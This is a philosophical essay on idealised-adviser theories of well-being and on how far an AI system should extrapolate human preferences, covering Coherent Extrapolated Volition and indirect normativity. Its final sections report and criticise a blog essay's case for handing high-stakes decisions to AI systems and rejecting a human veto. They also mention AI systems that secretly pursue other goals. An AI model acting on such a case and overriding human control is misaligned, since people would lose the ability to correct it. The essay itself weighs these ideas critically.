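Two of the three prefer the village to scholarship, two prefer scholarship to exploring, and two prefer exploring to the village, so each life loses a majority vote to one of the others. The adviser could instead ask how strongly each of them prefers one life to another, but she would need a common scale for the villager's feelings and the explorer's. In a note, *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) cites Allan Gibbard's defence of the view that such comparisons pose the same problem within one person's life as between different people.

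The best reply is that the adviser doesn't have to be perfect. People often choose well between careers without having tried either. An adviser's ranking could be accurate enough to be useful even if it left some lives unranked, just as the word "bald" is useful although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. The thirsty woman's adviser doesn't need to have been poisoned to know that she shouldn't drink the poison.

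Murphy (1999) suggests that an account might escape Sobel's objection if it required less information. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) mentions an adviser who knows everything the actual person could know. But Loeb points out that limiting the adviser to the science of the person's own day would make what is good for people depend implausibly on how far science had advanced. Smoking might then have been good for someone in 1900, because nobody had yet shown that it causes lung cancer.

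In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) accepts that the objection succeeds against accounts that require the adviser to know what it is like to live every life. The objection is much weaker against an account that requires only a good idea of the main alternatives. But defenders of this less demanding account must explain why the adviser should stop learning at that point, if we consult him because he knows more.

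### An adviser who would rather you were dead

Sobel also worried that the adviser, after living so many lives and understanding so much, might regard his actual self's ordinary life as most of us would regard life after severe brain damage. The adviser might want his actual self to die rather than go on like that. On Railton's account, death would then be good for someone whose life seemed to be going well.

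Railton can reply that A+ has to consider what he would want if he were in A's circumstances, with A's tastes and no memory of anything better. But Railton admits that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set aside his own reaction when he imagines this. He compares the difficulty to a problem of measurement, in which giving someone the information needed to discover his interests disturbs the thing being measured. He points out that even asking people what they prefer can change their answers, and nobody concludes that they have no preferences. The comparison helps only if the disturbance is small enough to correct for, and in Sobel's example it is very large.

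Shemmer argues that requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote her well-being, which is what the account was supposed to explain. But without benevolence, it isn't clear what standards the adviser should use. If he wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, Shemmer says, we should conclude that he perversely wants her to suffer, which wouldn't show that hard work was good for her.

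In Shemmer's main example, which is less extreme, the adviser undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and wants his actual self to convert too. It would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert merely because the adviser wants it. Shemmer argues that the adviser can reasonably want his actual self to have a desire only if there is some rational way to acquire it, so his advice is limited by what he could reliably convey. This rules out advising the conversion, but also some good advice. If a labourer would love mathematics but nobody could convey to him why, his adviser couldn't reasonably want him to take it up, even though it seems that mathematics would be good for him. Shemmer concludes that we have to give up either such intuitions or the attempt to base well-being on desires.

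### Why the adviser's wishes should matter

Connie Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about, and that an idealised adviser's wishes may not. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults without sensing how much this hurts them. To understand her situation fully, her adviser must be able to feel what her friends feel. Once he can, he will probably want her to be gentler. But she lacks his sympathy, so she may not care what he wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of him would like him to.

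Rosati then argues that the idea of such an adviser may not even be coherent. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't normally change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity also means choosing what sort of person to become. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be able to change character completely, and might then have no personality of his own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, and that whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question.

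Rosati is not fully certain about her first argument. According to Shemmer, she allows that the adviser needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as his point of view addresses the concerns that made us seek it. In a later paper, she proposed that an adviser's wishes count only if he forms them under conditions the actual person accepts as authoritative. The blunt woman might accept an adviser who was calmer and knew more about her friends, but not one with a different temperament.

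Sarch (2011) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for some form of the requirement that a person's good must connect with what she can care about, and finds that none of them succeeds. If he is right, gentleness could be good for the blunt woman even if she were incapable of caring about it. This would answer Rosati, but it is awkward for subjectivists, who looked to desires because they thought a person's good had to matter to her.

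A defender of the requirement might apply it only to goods that a person already has. Gentleness would then meet the requirement if the woman came to value it once she was gentle, even though she doesn't care about it now. This version is too generous because people can come to value almost anything if someone changes them enough.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu gives a better reply to another of Rosati's arguments. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the blunt woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, her adviser's wishes concern something she already cares about, but if she has no such wish, Rosati's objection still holds.

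Someone may also accept that the adviser is coherent and still not see why his wishes should matter. Loeb notes that if a person's good has no connection with her motives, it is unclear why she should care about it. The same doubt arises if her good depends on the motives of an adviser who is very unlike her. Noggle reports that the philosopher Mark Johnston thought someone could reasonably answer "So what?" on learning that an ideal observer disagreed with her.

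Railton's account of motivation offers a partial answer. People usually wonder whether something is good for them because they suspect they know too little or haven't thought clearly. Hearing that they would still want it with full information would ease that worry, and hearing the opposite would increase it. So the fully informed adviser matters to someone who is already asking this question. Railton accepts that logic may not require her to change her desires in response, but he thinks people's tendency to do so is enough for a theory of what is good for them.

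### Which presentation of the facts counts

Brandt's procedure requires a person to represent the facts as vividly as possible. Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which may leave her with different desires. If so, the facts alone don't determine what she would want after learning them.

Experiments show that the way facts are presented can affect people's judgments. In *Goodness*, Geurts describes a study by Levin in which people rated minced beef. One group read that it was 75 per cent lean and the other that it was 25 per cent fat, which means the same thing. The first group rated its quality and taste higher. In a later study, the difference shrank when people had tasted the beef, but didn't disappear.

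Full-information theorists could reply that the adviser would know both descriptions and see that they were equivalent. This reply works well for beef, but less clearly for a patient deciding whether to have an operation. A film of the surgery might put her off, while meeting recovered patients might persuade her, and neither would tell her anything false. If she does both, the more recent experience may influence her most.

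The patient will be asleep during the operation, so the film shows her something she won't experience. A representation that concentrated on the weeks of recovery and the years afterwards would be a better forecast, in Sidgwick's sense, of what she would experience. But it wouldn't settle how vividly she should imagine a painful week compared with twenty healthy years, since she can't imagine twenty years at full length.

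### Enoch's challenge

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why subjectivists should idealise desires at all. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to put a new battery in her watch, because that makes the watch more likely to be right. But suppose the time were whatever her watch showed. A weak battery couldn't make the watch wrong, so she would no longer have this reason to replace it.

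Subjectivists think that desires make things good, just as the watch in the second case determines what time it is. They can't say that informed desires are more likely to be correct, because on their view there is no independent fact for a desire to match. Enoch concluded that they face a dilemma. A theory based on people's actual desires fits the spirit of subjectivism, but it implies that the woman should drink the poison. A theory based on idealised desires gives better answers, but the natural reason for idealising assumes that there are independent facts about value.

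Enoch didn't think that giving better answers was enough to justify appealing to a fully informed self, since many theories could be devised to give the right answers. David Lewis observed that people ordinarily try to imagine an option more fully when they wonder whether it is good. This didn't satisfy Enoch, who thought that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to find. He conceded that his objection is weaker against philosophers who want to revise our ordinary ideas about value. Sobel points out that Brandt and Railton were doing this, so the concession is a large one.

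Sobel replied in 2009 that idealising tracks what the options would be like. He compares it to a careful ice-cream tasting. The organisers have people cleanse their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They want each person to taste each flavour as it really is, so that her own preference settles which one she likes best. They don't need a theory of which flavour people ought to like.

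Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture isn't fully a desire for the thing itself. The woman with the glass wants a refreshing drink, and in a sense she never wanted what is in it. A subjectivist who thinks that desires matter therefore has a reason to prefer desires that respond to what their objects are like. He also denies that relying on such desires makes a person's good alien to her. Hardly anyone avoids asking locals about restaurants for fear that the answers will give them desires that aren't really theirs.

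This is a convincing reason to give the adviser more information, but it justifies giving him more sympathy or more consistent desires only where he needs them to understand the options. Sobel also says that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast, and in 1994 he argued that nobody could have a perfect forecast of every life. His two papers are consistent only if an imperfect forecast is good enough for many choices. He acknowledges that his reply to Enoch leaves the earlier objections unanswered.

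Railton has another way to give the adviser something to track. He says clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest because of facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration and existing tastes. Those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed adviser, would want him to have clear liquids, and the adviser's wish doesn't make the liquids good for him. Railton compares this to uranium decay. A fully informed physicist might give a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth, but the laws of physics make that the right probability, whatever the physicist thinks. Enoch could still ask why these facts determine Lonnie's interest. Railton identifies them as the ones that lead to the adviser's wishes, so he still needs a reason for consulting that adviser rather than another.

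Some philosophers avoid the challenge by going back to actual desires. Donald Hubin counts only what people already want for its own sake, and uses information to find the means. The woman wants to quench her thirst and stay alive, so he can explain why the poison is bad for her without imagining an adviser. Noggle suggests something similar for cases like Dave's, since a lonely man may already have a general desire that a cat would satisfy. Noggle gives most weight to the central concerns that make someone the person she is. He thinks idealisers were misled by a comparison with belief. Improving someone's beliefs can safely remove whatever is peculiar to her point of view, because what is true is true for everyone, but what is good for her may depend on those peculiarities.

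Enoch replied that these philosophers also have to say why some actual desires count and others don't. Sobel thinks Enoch's alternative is worse, because it gives authority even to desires the person disowns. An addict who hates her craving wouldn't feel that her good was more her own if it included satisfying the craving.

### Carlsmith's problems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had regarded an idealising view as his best guess about ethics, but came to doubt that an idealised self could have the authority many people hope for. He considers values in general, including what a person should want for others. He imagines that someone gives him full information by enlarging his brain to the size of a galaxy. This being, whom he calls galaxy Joe, wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors. It can't explain the appeal, but says the patterns are a bit like happiness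 and probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks how he could tell whether galaxy Joe has understood something precious or has just turned into an alien.

Nobody can answer this by checking whether galaxy Joe has kept Carlsmith's values, because on an idealising view Carlsmith's values are whatever the right idealisation produces. This would be less of a problem for a machine with its goal written in its program, because its designers could make it more intelligent and check that the goal stayed the same. But people have conflicting desires, habits and intuitions, and idealisation is supposed to turn these into a single set of values.

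Different ways of becoming fully informed may give different results. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist knows it would do the same to him. He can see this change as brainwashing or as an insight he hasn't had yet, but if he reads the novel he will call it an insight. The order in which he learns things may matter too. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, and he might end up with different values depending on whether he read the novel first or last.

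Railton argued that we often know how one new fact would change a person's desires, and that a long series of such changes might lead all the way to A+, the fully informed version of that person. He admitted that this assumes the order in which the person learns the facts makes no difference in the end, and called that a big "if".

Carlsmith raises a problem of circularity about what determines the right way to idealise a person. If her present attitudes determine it, she may be undecided or mistaken about this as well, and it is unclear why her opinions about methods should outrank her other values. If her idealised attitudes determine it, she has to know how to idealise those. Carlsmith compares this to a group that tries to use the best voting procedure to choose the best voting procedure.

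An idealised self doesn't gain authority just by approving of the process that produced it. Someone who could brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips could probably also make her grateful for it. Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter either. If a person's values were defined as whatever ten copies of her would agree on after a thousand years of thought, she could ask why the standard shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years.

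Carlsmith considers the hope that all reasonable methods would reach much the same conclusions. They might, and if not, they might still agree on a good deal. He thinks hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake. One argument is that people should bet on convergence because they have nothing to lose if it fails. A reader objected that people with firm convictions might abandon them for the arbitrary result of one method. The bet makes more sense for someone who has little idea what she values.

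Carlsmith's third problem, passivity, would remain even if every method gave the same answer. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and she then becomes fully informed. Under the theory, she should now do whatever she would do in her present situation. But she is still trying to find out what to do, and she has no better-informed self to consult. At some point she has to choose for herself rather than work out what someone else would choose.

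Carlsmith thinks of idealised selves as possible advisers, and he sees how far to listen to each one as partly a matter of choice. He concludes that people have to make some of these choices now. When a friend was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self. Carlsmith is inclined to trust a version of himself that could see any place or time but was no cleverer than he is. He becomes less confident in his imagined advisers as they become stranger.

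Even if the thirsty woman listens to the self who knows nothing about the poison, drinking it would be a mistake, because she wants to live. The altruist deciding whether to read the novel has a much more open choice. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete account of how such a choice could be more than arbitrary. Another reader answered that everyone's starting point is arbitrary anyway, which may be true but doesn't help the altruist decide.

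### How much the objections prove

Only Sobel's argument about first-hand knowledge and Rosati's about the adviser with no fixed character could show that idealisation is impossible. Both apply to an adviser who fully appreciates every possible life. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need that ability to recommend clear liquids, because he only has to compare the effects of two drinks. The arguments matter more for someone who wants to know which whole life would be best for her. She may have to accept that some lives can't be ranked.

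Velleman's objection and Carlsmith's worries about order and method suggest that idealisation may have no single result. An idealised self could then keep its authority where all the reasonable versions agreed. All versions of the altruist might, for example, warn him against the same bad investment. But if some remained altruists and others became egoists, none could claim to be the one he had to obey.

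The adviser who wants his actual self dead, the blunt woman's sympathetic adviser and galaxy Joe show only that idealisation can go too far. Johnston's "So what?" shows the same if it is a reaction to how strange the adviser has become. These objections get stronger as the adviser changes more, and they do not apply to a friend who has just seen someone poison the glass.

Enoch asks why the result of an idealisation should count. His challenge would apply even if the idealisation were possible, had one result and changed very little. Sobel's reply answers it for information about what the options are like. Carlsmith's point about passivity also applies however good the adviser is, because the person still has to decide whether to take the advice.

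## How far preferences should be extrapolated

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say what a very capable AI system should do for people who may be wrong about what they want. He had to decide how far to extrapolate their preferences. At one extreme is an adviser who is just like the woman he advises except that he knows her drink is poisoned, and she has every reason to listen to him. At the other is an adviser with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom she has much less reason to listen to.

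Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is in it. It is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knew this wouldn't be helping Fred by handing him box A. She could tell him about box B, let him look inside both, or quietly move the diamond to box A. She would hardly notice that she was extrapolating his preferences, because Fred would be almost the same person after learning that one fact.

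Yudkowsky then imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want an AI's program to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. He would have to give up many of his people's beliefs and consider moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Small accidents along the way could lead him to write quite different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. But some of his present wishes apply to AI. He wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

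### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky described three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability. Fred's volition about bananas has spread if the best possible prediction is a 30 per cent chance that he will want one tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated preference to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were.

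| Distance | The present person's reaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Would readily agree if someone explained it | Taking box B |
| Medium | Would find it obvious, but only after long education and argument | Sparing a man he hates |
| Long | Finds it "blankly incomprehensible" | Giving enormous value to cheesecake |

In the medium-distance case, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the killing. Yudkowsky says that if people routinely edited their own emotions, we would probably call this a short distance. So the distance of an extrapolation depends partly on what people are used to.

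He called the three quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled. Distance combines how firm the steps of an extrapolation are with how easily the result can be explained, and these don't always go together. A computer's proof that a chess position is won in 549 moves has firm steps, but nobody can explain the moves. A religious conversion may be easy to explain to the convert's earlier self even if no firm steps led to it.

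Yudkowsky wanted the AI system to work out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The system would then act where these extrapolated preferences agreed, giving less weight to those that were hard to explain to people as they are now, inconsistent, or hard to predict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives his later version, in which the extrapolated people know everything the AI system knows, can consider all the arguments as fast as it can, and understand themselves perfectly. They would be very different from anyone alive. Where they still disagreed, for example about pizza toppings, the system would let people choose for themselves. Arbital advises against giving this goal to the first such system. It recommends giving that system a limited task instead,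 and suggests that its builders might agree to give the goal to a second.

Yudkowsky recommended a much stricter limit for people who want to help their friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere in someone's life for that person's own good. But he thought an AI system would have to extrapolate further to allow for moral progress. For example, many slaveholders in 1800 had heard the arguments against slavery and still disagreed.

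### Warnings and commands

Yudkowsky thought that very distant selves should be able to warn us more easily than they can command us. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. He thought this was probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but might not be a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with it.

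He gave no thresholds for this rule. As an illustration, suppose the AI system blocks an action if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that the distant selves would object, and promotes something only if there is at least a 95 per cent chance that they would want it to. At 80 per cent, the system protects existing cheesecakes but doesn't change anyone's diet.

Whether 95 per cent is a sensible threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let C be the cost of promoting something that turns out to be worthless, B the cost of failing to promote something valuable, and p the probability that it is valuable. Promoting it has the lower expected cost if

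(1 − p)C < pB, or p > C / (B + C).

The threshold is 0.95 only if C is 19 times B. That ratio is plausible for cheesecake because a civilisation built around it would be hard to undo, whereas people who eat little of it this century can eat more in the next, when they may understand why it matters.

The same 95 per cent threshold does badly when the harm comes from waiting. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant selves would want every patient under general anaesthetic to have a second drug, because they believe, for reasons nobody today can follow, that patients suffer terribly without it. If withholding a drug that patients need is ten times as bad as giving one they don't, the threshold for giving it should be 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A system that required 95 per cent would withhold the drug and risk leaving patients to suffer.

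Someone could also phrase this as a warning not to operate without the drug, and the system would then act at 30 per cent. The rule therefore needs a distinction that doesn't depend on wording. Yudkowsky offered one based on how much of the future an intervention leaves open. The system needs less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer people into one. By this standard, it could deflect an asteroid on fairly weak agreement, because people could still do almost anything afterwards. The distinction is less useful if nearly every future is disastrous. If only one plan in a hundred would stop a deadly infection from spreading worldwide, the system can't rule out the disaster without steering people into that plan.

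The designers set this limit, and any exact figure will be somewhat arbitrary, though they can defend it better if they know how much harm would come from setting it too high or too low. Yudkowsky demoted the rule almost as soon as he had written it, because he worried that demanding so much agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He decided that it was mainly a rule for the extrapolated people to adopt later if they wanted it.

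### Letting each self approve the next

Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thought America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition if it led there. If someone had shown people in 1800 the whole outcome and asked them to approve it, they might well have refused. But nobody asked them, and each generation only had to accept the changes made in its own time.

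An extrapolation could similarly take the present person a short distance, ask the resulting person whether to continue, and stop when one of these successive selves refused. Yudkowsky came close to this idea when he suggested letting our medium-distance selves decide whether to follow our long-distance ones. He could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he wanted "a comprehensible reason" for doing so.

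Small risks add up over many steps. If each of 20 independent steps is sound with probability 0.95, the chain is sound with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. For the chain to reach 0.9, each step would have to be sound with probability of about 0.995. The risks add up more slowly if the steps aren't independent. If all of them depended on a single assumption and were otherwise safe, the chain would be as reliable as one step.

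These figures assume that mistakes are never corrected, but a later self might correct one. If each step has a 20 per cent chance of correcting an earlier mistake, the twentieth self will be on the right track with probability 0.80. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the probability is about 0.41.

Mistakes about facts are easier to repair than mistakes about values. If a step leaves Fred with a false belief about which plants are edible, he will keep encountering evidence against it. But if a step makes him indifferent to strangers, the next version of Fred will use his new values to judge what to do, and may see nothing to repair. Carlsmith's altruist would be in this position if a novel turned him into an egoist.

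One way to catch such changes is to ask whether the person approves of the step both before and after it. In a discussion of an addict's desire for heroin below Stuart Armstrong's forum post *CEV* (the usual abbreviation of Yudkowsky's proposal), one participant suggested asking whether an earlier version of the addict would have wanted the desire removed, and whether a version without it, but otherwise hardly changed, would be glad to have lost it. A similar test would reject the novel, because the altruist objects to its effect before he reads it. But it would also reject some improvements. Fred might approve of losing his hatred of Steve, because he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, but a contented slaveholder might not approve of becoming an abolitionist.

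Arbital restricts the kind of change instead of its size. It counts a change in someone's moral beliefs as progress if the person learned facts, considered more arguments or came to understand themselves better, and this caused the change. This would exclude a future in which people had accidentally made themselves blissful while altering their own brains. But it wouldn't clearly exclude the novel, which contains no false statements and may well contain arguments.

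When each self approves the next, the person being extrapolated has more say over the limit than when designers set a threshold. But the designers still choose the size of the steps and the direction of the first one, and two chains of approved steps may end in different results. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different starting procedures might settle on different results, each best by its own standard, but he didn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. The selves at the end of each chain would probably think their own result was nice, though, so their approval wouldn't help anyone choose between the chains.

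### Agreeing first and extrapolating afterwards

In his post, Armstrong worried that people's preferences would diverge as they were extrapolated. Ideology predicts little about whether a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian will be polite or rude to their neighbours. It predicts more about how they will vote, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Each one's paradise might be hell for the others. Armstrong therefore thought it would be better to construct a coherent volition for humanity first and extrapolate it afterwards.

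For example, all three might agree today that no child should die of an infection that a cheap drug would cure. By learning more about medicine, they can find out which drugs to buy, without having to work out what the Christian would believe after a million years of studying theology.

Several readers of *CEV* thought extrapolation might bring people closer together. One defender of Yudkowsky's proposal replied that people with accurate expectations would mostly stop thinking in abstract terms and consider their ideals only as they applied to particular situations they might live in. A Marxist, for instance, would know what daily life in his utopia was like. Another reader expected people to compromise more as they learned more, which he thought they had done throughout history. Someone else parodied this hope as the belief that people who disagree with you were badly brought up or haven't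 understood the maths, and will get over it. Nobody knows who is right, because no group of people has ever been fully informed.

Armstrong's order of operations limits extrapolation to what people already agree on, and they may agree on a mistake. Most white Americans in 1800 opposed interracial marriage. If someone had treated that opposition as settled and added only better information, they might have found a more effective way to prevent such marriages.

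Someone also has to choose a rule for combining people's wishes, whether before or after extrapolating them. Arbital discusses Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament whose delegates bargain with one another. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate judges a bargain against what would happen if one of them, chosen at random, became dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a few malicious people could exploit this. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone else, that a good future is worth 1 to each of the others, and that hell is worth −100. For the others, the lottery is worth

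0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other 99 per cent would do slightly better to give the malicious 1 per cent the whole future in exchange for a promise to do no harm. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the rule. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem wasn't smart enough to carry out his proposal, and that this might include him.

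A commenter on *CEV* proposed a different limit, under which the AI system acts only on wishes that a person has now and would still have after extrapolation. Fred wants the diamond both before and after he learns which box it is in, so the system could give it to him. The limit also leaves people some control if the system extrapolates their wishes badly. But it would let the slaveholder block his own moral improvement.

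### Reflection by recognisable people

EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as an attempt to specify an AI system's values indirectly, for example by referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Yudkowsky's proposal is one such attempt. Christiano (2012) tried to define another exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He imagined a simulated person in a hypothetical environment with access to very powerful computers. She thinks about what she values for as long as she likes, and the AI system adopts the values she settles on.

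Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI system pursued it without restrictions. But he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The process starts with a recognisable person, which makes it easier to trust than a self too distant to imagine. She can study moral philosophy for a century, or ask copies of herself to criticise her conclusions. But she may not stay recognisable if she can also use the computers to improve her own mind. To be sure that she stayed recognisable, designers would have to forbid such improvements and perhaps limit her time. They might also want to include more than one person. Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating the person someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell.

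Suppose the designers give a hundred people a thousand years. A critic can ask why not more people or more time, as with Carlsmith's ten copies of one person. The designers could answer by looking at how the group's conclusions change. If the group agreed by year 300 and still agreed in year 1,000, another thousand years would probably make little difference. If it reversed itself every century, its final answer would depend mainly on when the designers stopped it. A group might also agree because nobody dared to question its views, so it would be worth running several groups that couldn't communicate.

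The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that real people do something similar. In what they call the long reflection, humanity would first protect itself from catastrophes that could destroy it. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to decide what kind of future to aim for, avoiding irreversible choices in the meantime. This wouldn't require anyone to trust a simulation, and the participants could keep living among other people.

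But someone would have to stop impatient countries and companies from making irreversible choices of their own, and whoever had that power could use it to settle the discussion in their favour. Most people may also have little interest in moral philosophy. The participants would decide when to stop, which makes the limit less arbitrary than a date the designers picked. But over several centuries the participants would change, and each generation would inherit the mistakes of the last.

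### A moderately more capable judge

Organisers of a forecasting tournament who shared Gooen's worry about a judge that was too smart could choose one only slightly more capable than themselves. This judge would be more likely to understand a question as they meant it. If its verdict surprised them, they could ask for its reasons and would have a good chance of following them. But it would also make more mistakes about the facts than a smarter judge would.

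Suppose the judge reads a question as intended with probability s, and is then right with probability a. When it reads the question differently, suppose its verdict is right by the organisers' standards only half the time. Its overall chance of being right is

sa + (1 − s)/2.

The table compares three judges using invented figures. Its last column shows the reward for better beliefs, calculated as in the earlier table of fallible judges.

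| Judge | Reads the question as intended | Right if it does | Right overall | Reward for better beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly more capable | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Moderately more capable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 52% |
| Far more capable | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 36% |

With these figures, the organisers should choose the judge in the middle, but the best choice depends on the question. If they ask how many people died of resistant infections last year, they should choose the most capable judge, because it will probably understand them. They have more reason to choose a moderately capable judge for questions about values, where other readings are more likely.

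Such questions also show a weakness in the table, which counts verdicts as right according to the organisers' interpretation. A judge with a similar outlook may share the organisers' moral mistakes. In 1800, a judge slightly wiser than most white Americans might have condemned slavery but upheld the ban on interracial marriage, and organisers at the time might have agreed with both verdicts.

The organisers would have trouble saying what counts as a moderate gap in moral judgment, because nobody knows how to measure one. They could instead choose the most capable judge whose verdicts people accept after, say, a week of explanation, but a judge might pass this test by being persuasive. They could also put the same question to a series of increasingly capable judges. If the verdicts agreed, it wouldn't matter much which judge they chose. If the weaker judges said yes and the strongest said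 no, the organisers would at least know that the answer depended on how far they were willing to defer.

### Handing decisions to reflective AI systems

Governments and companies may face a similar choice if real AI systems come to think about ethics more deeply than any person has. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues warned of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems replace them in the economy and government. *Better Futures*, a series of essays published the same year by the research organisation Forethought, argued that much of the future's expected value lies in the few outcomes close to the best possible. If so, people could avoid catastrophe and still lose most of the future's potential value.

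The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger wants systems that revise their values through philosophical reflection, and expects them to become wiser, kinder and faster than human decision-makers. Nearly every past society did things that later ones considered appalling, so it would be surprising if the present one did not.

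The essay also argues that small moral mistakes could lose a great deal of value. On one theory of population ethics, the best world is the one with the most total welfare. On another, an extra happy life is good only if its welfare is above a certain level. The best world on the first theory might contain vast numbers of people whose lives were barely worth living, and on the second theory that world might be worse than an empty one. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world optimised for a compromise between reasonable theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one optimised for the right theory, and that a world nobody had optimised would have less than a tenth of that. These guesses depend on value continuing to grow as people use more of the universe's resources, which someone who mainly wants her family and neighbours to live well may not accept.

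Like Yudkowsky, Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want to follow every extrapolation, and says it could be disastrous to hand decisions over to an AI system "after it carries out arbitrary reflection". Bentham's Bulldog thinks people should first have strong evidence that the system isn't secretly pursuing other goals. The system should also have coherent preferences, remain willing to revise them, be very good at philosophy, and have a record of good decisions where less was at stake. People would hand over more decisions as it became more capable, and most decisions only once it was immensely more capable than they were. A moderately capable judge, by contrast, is attractive because it isn't immensely more capable than people.

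It is hard to see how people could check that a system was that good at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests. Philosophers can recognise an argument as better than their own, but a test based on their approval may favour systems that agree with or flatter them. The handoff would matter most where the system reached conclusions that philosophers rejected. People would ask the system whether these were objective truths or just its own opinions. In trusting its answer, they would be relying on whatever had earlier convinced them that it was good at philosophy.

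Bentham's Bulldog also uses the poisoned drink to argue that if there are objective values a person's idealised self would care about, she should care about them now, just as the drinker should already avoid the poison. But the drinker would agree as soon as someone told her about the poison, whereas Bentham's Bulldog expects the right moral view to look "bizarre and alien" to people today. The argument therefore uses a short-distance example to support extrapolation over a medium or long distance. People might end up like Conitzer's ants, whose human servants sent some of them off at nearly the speed of light.

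The essay's best reply is that values will become alien anyway. People in a million years will probably care about very different things unless someone locks in today's values, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. So alien values aren't a special disadvantage of handing decisions to AI. But when values drift over centuries, each generation can resist the changes it dislikes. Handing decisions to AI might bring the same changes within a few years, while the people who object to them are still alive.

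Some critics object that a handoff would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital, and that denying them a say would disenfranchise far more beings. The essay also proposes a bargain in which people control the solar system and AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. People who care mostly about life on and around Earth would lose little. This negotiated limit would restrict where distant values applied, but not how distant they could be.

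Anthropic sets its own limit on extrapolation in the principles it wrote for its AI system Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, Anthropic hopes Claude will follow it. If there isn't, Claude should follow any consensus that would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the document's own ideals, as refined by forms of reflection that people committed to those ideals "would readily endorse". The last option resembles Yudkowsky's short distance, although people have to endorse the method of reflection rather than its result. The first option has no such limit, so it would apply however strange the true ethics turned out to be.

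Another possible limit is a human veto. Bentham's Bulldog rejects it, arguing that a novice with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves wouldn't improve his play. In chess, though, everyone agrees on what winning is, and Carlsen's results show how good he is. A veto may be worth having if the system has a small chance of being disastrously wrong.

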